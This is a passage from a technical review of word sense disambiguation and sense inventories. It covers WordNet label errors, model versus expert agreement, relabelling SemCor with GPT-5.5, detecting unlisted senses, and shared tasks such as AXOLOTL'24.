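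Σ n(g)(n(g) − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Philippov and colleagues therefore compared their merged senses with 1,000 random merges that had the same number and sizes of groups for each word. They used the 307 contested items that stayed in the test after review.

| Model | WordNet senses | Merged senses | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.1% | 87.0% | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.8% | 86.6% | 21.8 |
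| Claude Fable 5 | 68.1% | 87.3% | 19.2 |

Random merging raised these scores by only 9.2 to 9.8 points on average, so a little under half of the gain comes from simply having fewer senses. The rest arises because Glite merges the senses that models confuse. The lexicographers' kappa rose by 0.203 with Glite and by an average of 0.093 with random merging. None of the 1,000 random mergings did as well as Glite on any of these measures.

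The control would give the same result even if every merged distinction were real, because related senses are harder to tell apart and lexicographers are more likely to group them. For example, merging the "lender" and "building" senses of "bank" would raise a score on that word, but people can usually tell an institution from a building when the sentence requires it.

Glite's makers grouped the senses using their own judgement, and they have a commercial interest in the inventory. When Philippov and colleagues used three public inventories instead, the models' average on the contested items rose from 66.3% to between 78.3% and 81.2%. The direction of the effect therefore holds across the inventories, but its size depends on who groups the senses. Still, Glite best matches the divisions in five professional dictionaries, at 76.5%, compared with 72.9% for the closest public alternative, the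 Coarse Sense Inventory (CSI).

Senses can also be grouped by matching them to another dictionary. In *Coarse-Grained Sense Inventories Based on Semantic Matching between English Dictionaries*, Kikuchi, Ono and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to match WordNet's definitions with those in Cambridge dictionaries, and grouped WordNet senses that matched the same Cambridge sense. For example, "utter aloud" and "express in words" both matched "to speak words". To check the groups, they gave GPT-4o a sentence that used one sense and asked whether the word had the meaning of another sense from the same group. The answer was yes in 67.5% of cases for groups based on the learner's dictionary, compared with 38.8% for CSI, which suggests that CSI groups many clearly different senses together. However, GPT-4o was also used to build the new groups, so the comparison favours the similarity judgements used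 to build them. The method also produced some doubtful groups, such as one that merges finding a lost object with making a discovery.

### Models compared with experts

If experts disagree about the contested items, a model can't be expected to match a single label every time. A more informative test is whether models agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, on the 307 items.

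| Pair | WordNet senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A model and an expert | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With WordNet's senses, the models agree with the experts statistically significantly less than the experts agree among themselves. With merged senses, the difference disappears. With each of the three public inventories, the models score slightly below the experts, but the difference is not significant. On coarse distinctions, then, the best models of mid-2026 behave much like another expert, even for difficult items. The fine distinctions are partly a matter of taste, but taste alone would not make the models agree with the experts less than the experts agree with each other.

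The agreement between models is too high to come from accuracy alone. With merged senses, each model is right about 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, two models would both be right on 0.87² ≈ 76% of items and give the same wrong answer on at most 0.13² ≈ 2%. They would agree on no more than 78% of items, but a kappa of 0.932 corresponds to about 93% agreement here. Some overlap in errors is natural because certain items are harder for everybody, but Philippov and colleagues think the models also share biases from similar training text. For a 180-page "negotiation text", all three models chose the "discussion" sense of "negotiation", while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence for a sense than agreement among several independent experts.

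### The same answers under three sets of labels

A label can also be wrong. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the old label for "study" was the activity of investigating, but the next sentence refers to "the report", and all three lexicographers chose the written document. To measure how much such errors matter, Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers from each system against three successive sets of labels for the same items.

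| System | 2017 labels | 2022 corrections | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH (specialised system) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC (specialised system) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

GPT-5.5's error rate falls from 14.6% under the 2017 labels to 4.4% under lexEN, so about 70% of its apparent errors disappear without any change in its answers. SANDWiCH beats every language model in the table under the 2017 labels but trails the best of them by ten points under lexEN. One possible reason is that SANDWiCH learned some of the original annotators' habits along with the meanings.

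In the last step, a label could change only where GPT-5.5 disputed it, so it could remove errors that counted against GPT-5.5 but not errors that counted in its favour.

Philippov and colleagues checked whether the lexEN corrections also raised other models' scores. GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points, Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3 and Gemini gained 2.8. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini had not helped to select items, and Claude Fable 5 came out only after the selection. It also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the contested items, which would be surprising if the new labels merely reflected GPT-5.5's preferences. This evidence would be stronger if the models were more independent of each other. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged items would be a better check, and they say they intend to do this.

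The larger step, a 6.4-point gain for GPT-5.5, doesn't depend on their selection, because it comes from corrections that another group published in 2022, years before these models existed. The models could have seen those labels in training, but they could equally have seen the older, wrong ones. They can't have memorised the lexEN labels, which are more recent than GPT-5.5. In that last step, GPT-5.5's grade changed from wrong to right on 190 items and from right to wrong on 5.

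### Relabelling SemCor

The same problem affects SemCor, the corpus from which probes and older systems learn. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose a sense for every labelled instance in SemCor, at a cost of $866. Its choice differed from the existing label for 21.3% of all instances and 29.9% of verbs. The rates for the open model Gemma 4 31B were nearly the same.

No lexicographer checked the new labels, so this figure isn't an error rate. SemCor's human annotators disagreed about 21.4% of the time, going by the agreement figure that Erk and colleagues report. The amount of disagreement alone would therefore be consistent with GPT-5.5 being no better than another human annotator.

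Retraining provides better evidence. Philippov and colleagues trained three older systems on the new labels and kept everything else the same. BEM, the simplest of the three, compares a vector for the word in its sentence with a vector for each definition.

| System | 2017 test labels: old → new training labels | 2022 test labels: old → new training labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 |
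| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 |

The systems gain 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test. People labeled that test, so a system that had learned only GPT-5.5's peculiarities should have done worse. The gains are larger with the 2022 corrections, as expected if some of the improved answers are wrong according to the older labels.

GPT-5.5's relabelling reduced the share of instances labelled with WordNet's first (most common) sense from 73.7% to 68.1%. The retrained systems' gains therefore don't come from labelling more words with that sense, which would raise scores on tests where it is usually right. These systems gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on test items where another sense was correct and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on items where the first sense was correct. The original annotators seem to have chosen the first sense too readily, and systems trained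 on their labels did the same.

For centroids, the damage depends on how many examples a sense has. If a share m of a sense's examples really belong to another sense, its centroid becomes a mixture:

c′ = (1 − m) · c(own) + m · c(other)

In the earlier invented example, the centroids were (0.8, 0.2) for the riverside sense and (0.3, 0.7) for the lender sense. If the riverside sense has only five labelled examples and two of them are really about lenders, its centroid moves to (0.6, 0.4). With the correct centroids, a new financial use with the vector (0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.93 with the lender and 0.86 with the riverside, so the probe labels it correctly. With the contaminated centroid, the riverside cosine rises to 0.98 and the probe wrongly chooses the riverside. Two wrong labels among a hundred would barely move the centroid.

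The most typical error in SemCor seems to be the reverse, a rare use labelled with the word's common sense. This distorts centroids less, because the common sense usually has many other examples. However, the rare sense loses an example and may fall below the minimum number that a study requires. The annotators' preference for the first sense also affects centroids less directly than it affects a trained classifier, because centroids ignore sense frequencies.

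Wrong labels lower a probe's score a second time if researchers also use SemCor for testing, as Teglia and colleagues did. If all of GPT-5.5's changes were corrections, a probe that always chose the right sense would match SemCor's labels only 78.7% of the time. The limit would be lower for ambiguous words alone, because words with only one listed sense leave no room for disagreement and so raise the overall figure. The best frozen model's score of about 71 would then be close to the maximum. If only half of the changes were corrections, the limit for all words would be about 89%, and the model would have more room to improve. Label errors may also explain part of the gap between SemCor and the Oxford examples, because a dictionary's example sentences are already listed under a definition and nobody has to decide the sense afterwards.

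Philippov and colleagues have released the relabelled corpus, so researchers could rebuild the centroids and measure the difference. But a language model, GPT-5.5, produced the new labels, so a higher score might partly reflect biases it shares with the probed model.

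## Senses missing from the inventory

A sense can be missing from a test for three reasons. The inventory may have no entry for the meaning. It may have an entry but no labelled examples, as with most of WordNet's senses. Or the researchers' selection rules may exclude the word or the sense.

Selection rules can remove many words from a test. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, tested whether language models mention all of a noun's meanings when they define it. They kept only 164 of their initial 1,780 nouns, those that occur in SemCor with at least two senses. This rule ensured that every noun had several meanings in real use, but it also dropped any noun whose second meaning does not occur in SemCor's 352 texts, even if that meaning is common elsewhere.

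Researchers can relax a selection rule and infer vectors for listed senses that lack examples. A meaning missing from the inventory is harder to handle, because every available answer is wrong and nothing in the data indicates this.

### Uses that lexicographers couldn't label

When three lexicographers reviewed 363 doubtful items for lexEN, the corrected version of the standard tests, they could decline to choose a sense and give a reason. Philippov and colleagues report how many items at least one reviewer declined for each reason:

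| Reason | Items |
|---|---|
| No sense applies | 57 |
| The inventory covers the use inadequately | 34 |
| The text is defective | 8 |

Some items appear in more than one row, and 77 items had at least one refusal. In one, a writer wishes that political leaders were "mute", meaning deliberately silent. WordNet's definition is "unable to speak because of hereditary deafness", and all three lexicographers declined to choose it. In another, a web page has an "input field" where users type a calculation. For "input", WordNet lists a component of production and a signal going into an electronic system. Two lexicographers declined both, and the third settled for the signal.

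WordNet has no entry for the phrase "even as", which means "at the very same time as". When a news report describes New York trying to escape a commitment "even as Chicago and other cities are moving to institute it", the test therefore treats "even" as a separate word, and none of its senses fits. WordNet would need an entry for the whole phrase rather than another sense of "even". A word may also fit no listed sense because the text is defective, which isn't a gap in the inventory. For instance, a translator from French produced the phrase "points of growth", in which "points" corresponds to nothing in the original.

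The 57 items make up 16% of those reviewed, but this isn't the rate at which WordNet lacks a sense in ordinary text. The lexicographers saw only items where most variants of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing label. Missing senses are probably more common among these items than in the whole test, because when no sense is right, the annotator and the model each have to pick a substitute and may pick different ones. More may remain among the 4,554 unreviewed items, wherever GPT-5.5 and the annotator picked the same substitute. The reviewers also disagreed about when a sense is missing. At least two declined to answer for only 27 of the 77 items, and all three for five. One reviewer chose "no sense applies" more readily than the others.

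Some senses are missing because the language has changed. The tests use WordNet 3.0, which dates from 2006 and so has no entry for "covid". This gap is easy to notice because a program that looks up the word finds nothing. A new meaning of an old word is harder to spot. WordNet 3.0 lists "tweet" as a bird's chirp but not as a social media post, so a program that looks up the word in a sentence about social media still finds senses and picks one, even though the right one is missing.

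Other gaps are simply omissions. *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish* (Lautenschlager, Hengchen and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 news text about developing the "pipeline" for coaching and executive positions. WordNet 3.0 defines "pipeline" only as a pipe for liquids or gases and as gossip. New editions of Open English Wordnet can fill such gaps, but the standard tests won't cover the added senses until somebody relabels their texts.

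### What a missing sense does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 uses, and the inventory lacks the right sense for 50 of them. A model chooses correctly for 90% of the other 950, which is 855 uses. If the annotators had to label everything, the 50 uses have substitute labels. The model may match anywhere from none to all of these:

lowest score = 855 / 1,000 = 85.5%

highest score = (855 + 50) / 1,000 = 90.5%

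More generally, let g be the share of uses with no right sense, a the model's accuracy on the rest, and m the share of substitute labels that it matches. Then:

score = (1 − g)a + gm

A model's possible scores span a range as wide as g, which is five points here and enough to reverse a ranking. If the model with 90% accuracy matches 10 of the 50 substitute labels, it scores 86.5%. A second model with 88% accuracy on the 950 uses that have a right answer gets 836 of them right. If it also matches 45 substitute labels, it scores 88.1% and ranks first, despite its lower accuracy on those 950 uses.

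Researchers can instead drop the 50 uses, as Philippov and colleagues did with the 27 items that at least two lexicographers declined to label. The first model then scores 855 / 950 = 90%, which is its true accuracy on the remaining uses. But this score doesn't measure how well the model understands the 50 dropped uses. A third option is to add "none of these" to the list of senses and count how often the model chooses it correctly.

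A model that fails to match a listed sense may still understand the word. If its vector for "mute" in the sentence about politicians is close to "silent" and far from "deaf", the model has represented the word well, but a test that accepts only the medical sense would count this as an error. A chat model could explain the sentence correctly and still have to return the number of a sense that doesn't fit.

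A match can be equally misleading, because a centroid probe always chooses the closest listed sense, however distant it is. In the earlier invented example, the riverside sense of "bank" had the centroid (0.8, 0.2) and the lender sense had (0.3, 0.7). Suppose the inventory lists only these two senses, and a sentence describes a pilot putting a plane into a steep bank. If the model gives this use the vector (−0.6, 0.5), its cosine is −0.59 with the riverside sense and 0.29 with the lender sense. The probe chooses the lender sense, and an annotator given the same two options might do so too. If so, the probe's answer would be scored as correct even though neither listed sense fits the sentence.

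Even a sensible match doesn't show that the model divides meanings the way the inventory does. For example, a model might have one broad category for people who don't speak, whether they can't or won't. In a sentence about someone born deaf, this category would match WordNet's sense of "mute". Only a sentence about deliberate silence could show that the model's category is broader.

### Detecting unlisted senses with a threshold

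The cosine of 0.29 in the flying example suggests a remedy. A program can require a minimum similarity t and report an unlisted sense whenever even the closest listed sense falls short of it:

report e as unlisted if max over s of sim(e, c(s)) < t

With a threshold of 0.5, the program would report the pilot's "bank" instead of assigning it to the lender.

Lautenschlager and colleagues tested this method on WordNet 3.0 and a standard Swedish dictionary. They computed vectors with XL-LEXEME, a model trained to give similar vectors to uses of a word with the same meaning. They built the sense vectors from the dictionary entries, where example sentences worked best for English and definitions worked best for Swedish. The texts came from recent news and from 1790 to 1860, so they could look for both new and forgotten meanings.

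To set the threshold, they needed uses with known missing senses, but a random sample contained few. So for each word they kept one listed sense at random, hid the others from the program, and checked whether it reported the uses of the hidden senses. They preferred a threshold that gave few false alarms, even if it missed many real cases. In one round of tests on English, an average of 72% of the reports were right, but the program found only 22% of the uses with hidden or missing senses.

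They then ran the program on new sentences and selected the uses it ranked as least similar to any listed sense. Three native speakers of each language checked whether any listed sense fitted each use. The table gives the share of uses for which at least two of the three found that none did.

| Texts | Random sample | Program's reports |
|---|---|---|
| English news, 2020 | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| English, 1810–1860 | 9.1% | 9.8% |
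| All English | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Swedish news, 2022 | 12.0% | 52.2% |
| Swedish, 1790–1830 | 21.1% | 77.5% |
| All Swedish | 16.6% | 64.7% |

In English, 277 of the 322 reports were false alarms, so a lexicographer would have to read about seven reports to find one unlisted use. The program did barely better than random selection on the historical texts. In Swedish, only 35% of reports were false alarms, but the researchers had extracted only the main senses from the dictionary, leaving out sub-senses, including figurative ones. Many of the "unlisted" uses may therefore be in the printed dictionary. A processing error also removed accented letters from the texts, turning "säger" ("says") into "sger".

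The 9.5% for the random English sample is the closest figure here to a general rate for WordNet, but it is probably too high because the researchers listed each synset only under its first word. "Car", for example, lacked the sense "cable car" because that synset lists "cable car" first. The researchers corrected this before the second round, so the program's real advantage over random selection may be larger than the table shows.

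Some of the correct reports are also doubtful. For example, the program compared "revolves around" with the senses of "revolve", although WordNet has a separate entry for the phrase. The English annotators also often disagreed about whether a sense fitted, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

The drop from 72% correct reports with hidden senses to 14% in real text isn't surprising, because hiding senses makes missing ones artificially common. Suppose a program reports 20% of the uses whose sense is missing and, wrongly, 4% of all other uses. In a sample of 3,000 uses, the results depend on how many lack a listed sense:

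| Uses without a listed sense | Correct reports | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 150 | 30 | 114 | 21% |

The program performs equally well in both rows, but when missing senses are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces more false reports than correct ones.

### How a system can win without finding a new sense

*AXOLOTL'24 Shared Task on Multilingual Explainable Semantic Change Modeling* (Fedorova, Mickus and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on a harder version of the problem. Participants received Finnish, Russian and German texts from an older and a newer period, with dictionary entries for the older senses only. For each use of a word in the newer texts, a system had to choose an old sense or create a label for a new one.

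The organisers supplied a simple threshold method as a baseline. It groups the newer uses into clusters and compares the first use in each cluster with the old senses. If every cosine similarity is below 0.3, the whole cluster counts as a new sense. The organisers chose 0.3 by looking at five Russian words.

Each system received two scores. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well a system's groups match the correct ones, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect match. The F1 score covers only the uses that have an old sense. The table shows the results of the winning team, Deep-change, with the baseline's ARI for comparison.

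| | Finnish | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of novel senses | 14% | 21% | 57% |
| Deep-change, F1 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Deep-change, ARI | 63.8 | 54.3 | 5.9 |
| Threshold baseline, ARI | 2.3 | 2.2 | 7.9 |

Deep-change had the best average on both measures. The team's paper, *Deep-change at AXOLOTL-24* (2024), describes models for detecting novel senses, but the winning entry assigned every use to an old sense. This did little harm in Finnish and German, where most senses are old, but in Russian, where most are new, the entry's ARI fell below even that of the crude baseline. The F1 score doesn't reflect this problem because it excludes uses with new senses. It can even favor such a system, which has fewer ways to get old senses wrong because it never labels them as new.

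The word for "honey" in the Russian data shows the trade-off. Of its five new uses, two had the old sense of the bees' product, two referred to something pleasant, and one referred to an alcoholic drink. Deep-change gave all five the old sense and was right twice. A rival system, WooperNLP, correctly found three senses but labelled the two uses of the old sense as new, and got a lower F1 score than Deep-change.

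The Russian figure of 57% may also exaggerate how much the language changed. The old senses came from a nineteenth-century dictionary and the new ones from Wiktionary, which often divides meanings more finely. The organisers tried to match the two by hand, for example by linking Wiktionary's separate senses for a plant and its seeds to a single older entry. But they think the remaining differences may have made some senses look new.

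### Grouping uses without a list

Word sense induction groups a word's uses by similarity instead of relying on a sense inventory. In principle, it could group the uses of "mute" for the silent politicians separately without a dictionary entry for that sense. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) tests such methods on nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor.

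Earlier tests had mostly used words with many senses. Mosolova and colleagues kept the natural mixture, including words with only one sense in the corpus, because an induction system also has to identify which words are ambiguous. They used B-cubed F1, which calculates precision and recall for each use of a word. Precision is the share of the use's group that has the same label, and recall is the share of all uses with that label that are in the group. Both are averaged over all uses, then combined into F1.

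Suppose a word has nine uses of a common sense and one of a rare sense. If a system puts all ten in one group, precision is (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.82 and recall is 1, so F is 0.90. A second system isolates the rare use but splits the common sense into groups of five and four. Its precision is 1 and its recall is (5 × 5/9 + 4 × 4/9 + 1) / 10 ≈ 0.56, so its F is only 0.71, even though it found the rare sense that the first system missed.

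| Method | Score on the test data |
|---|---|
| One group per word | 74.4 |
| PolyLM, the best earlier system | 72.7 |
| BERT vectors, with 150 extra sentences per word | 74.0 |
| BERT vectors, with help from Wiktionary | 76.0 |

No method without a dictionary beat the baseline of putting all uses of a word in one group. Like the most-frequent-sense baseline in disambiguation, this baseline is strong because one sense usually dominates. The vectors may still contain information about senses, because the hard part is often deciding how many groups to make. On the development data, dividing uses into groups did slightly better than the baseline for verbs, which have the most senses, but worse for nouns and adjectives.

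The only system to beat the rule uses Wiktionary's examples to help train the vectors, its sense labels to force certain sentences into the same group, and its entries to set the number of groups. This works even though Wiktionary and WordNet divide meanings differently, but it makes the method depend on a sense inventory again.

Mosolova and colleagues also asked chat models to sort the uses directly. On the development data, GPT-4o scored 66.9 and Llama 3.3 scored 64.2, both below the one-group rule's 73.6. The Llama models often stopped following the task when a word had more than about 300 uses. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

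Induction forms groups without an inventory, but this test scores them against SemCor's WordNet labels. If annotators had labelled the silent politicians with the medical sense of "mute", a system that correctly separated them from deaf people would lose points. Mosolova and colleagues point to a newer dataset by Herman and Jakubíček, designed to reduce this bias. It allows several human annotations of the same uses instead of a single correct division, so the reference is people's judgement rather than WordNet.

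### Substitutes and generated definitions

Words that could replace the target can also describe its meaning, and people can read them, unlike a cluster of vectors. BERT might replace "bank" with "lender" or "institution" in a sentence about a loan, and with "shore" in one about a canoe. Mosolova and colleagues report that Eyal and colleagues (2022) grouped such substitutes to find senses for about 16,000 words, then labelled the English Wikipedia with those senses.

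This method replaces the list of senses with BERT's own vocabulary. Eyal and colleagues covered only words that BERT stores as a single token, and BERT's vocabulary dates from 2018, so "Covid" is missing from their words, as it is from WordNet. Using substitutes also doesn't solve the problem of choosing the number of groups. An earlier system of this type scored 71.0 on Mosolova and colleagues' development data, again below the one-group rule. The usual tests of such systems compare their groups with labels from existing inventories.

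A language model can also write its own definition for each use of a word. For "mute" in the sentence about politicians, it could write "choosing not to speak" without having to find that meaning on a list. Meconi and colleagues tested such free explanations by having an expert judge them against his or her own understanding of the sentence.

Automatic scoring usually reintroduces a dictionary. Ellinger and colleagues compared each generated definition with WordNet's glosses and assigned it to the closest one if the similarity was at least 0.4. If a model correctly defined a meaning that WordNet lacks, the program would either discard the definition or credit the model with a different sense. Ellinger and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on WordNet.

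The second part of the AXOLOTL competition, in which systems defined the new senses, shows how much the reference dictionary can affect the result. The organisers scored the definitions against those in their dictionaries by averaging a measure of shared word sequences and a measure of similar meaning. The winning team, TartuNLP, scored 72.8 in Russian but 35.4 in Finnish and 32.0 in German. Its system retrieved definitions from Wiktionary, which was also the source of most of the correct Russian answers. In German, the reference defined "Fuß" ("foot") as "become afraid" when it occurred in the idiom for getting cold feet. TartuNLP's system retrieved definitions of the body part because Wiktionary doesn't treat the idiom as a sense of "Fuß".

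The scoring also ignored any word a team left out, and the highest Finnish score, 40.7, came from a team whose entry covered a single word. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) tests openly available models on the same data in the same three languages. Better models can improve the definitions, but a score based on similarity to one dictionary still penalises good definitions that use different wording or divide the meanings differently.

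Human judges can avoid this problem by deciding whether a definition fits the sentence without consulting a dictionary. They cost more, and they may accept a vague definition, such as "a kind of organisation", that doesn't show that the model distinguishes related meanings. Researchers could also ask a second person which of several sentences the definition fits. A vague definition would fail this test whenever it fits more than one sentence.

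### Languages with thinner inventories

English has an unusually large sense inventory. Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, reports that the largest multilingual framework for testing disambiguation covers only eighteen languages, all modern. Even a major dictionary may be unfinished. The Dictionary of Old Literary Finnish, which supplied the Finnish data for AXOLOTL, had reached only the letter P after several decades of work.

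These gaps can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model understands two languages equally well and is right on 90% of uses that have a listed sense. If the inventory lacks the right sense for 5% of uses in one language and 20% in the other, and annotators have to give every use a listed sense, the model's score can be anywhere from 85.5% to 90.5% in the first language and from 72% to 92% in the second. A ten-point difference between the languages could come entirely from the inventories.

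Many wordnets for other languages start from the English one. Their makers take an existing concept and look for words that express it in the new language. This saves years of work, but it passes on the gaps in the English original. A concept that English has no word for will also be missing from the new wordnet unless somebody adds it.

Ciletti's system, Inspicio, is designed to work without a sense inventory in the language of the text. A language model translates a Latin or Greek sentence into English, writes up to three definitions of the target word and suggests English equivalents. Inspicio then searches Open English Wordnet for the closest synsets. In the best set-up, the correct synset was among the first 50 results for 96% of 150 Latin and Greek perception verbs, such as those for seeing and hearing. A list of 50 is useful to a lexicographer who makes the final choice, but including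 the correct synset in such a list is much easier than picking it out.

The system still needs an inventory, since both the search results and the correct answers are English synsets. Ciletti chose perception verbs partly because English has good entries for them. Words tied to a particular culture often have no good entry. The Latin "consul", the title of a Roman magistrate, has no fitting synset, so an annotator would have to invent a sense or leave the word unlabelled. Because the test leaves out such words, the 96% result is weak evidence about the words for which Latin most needs its own inventory.
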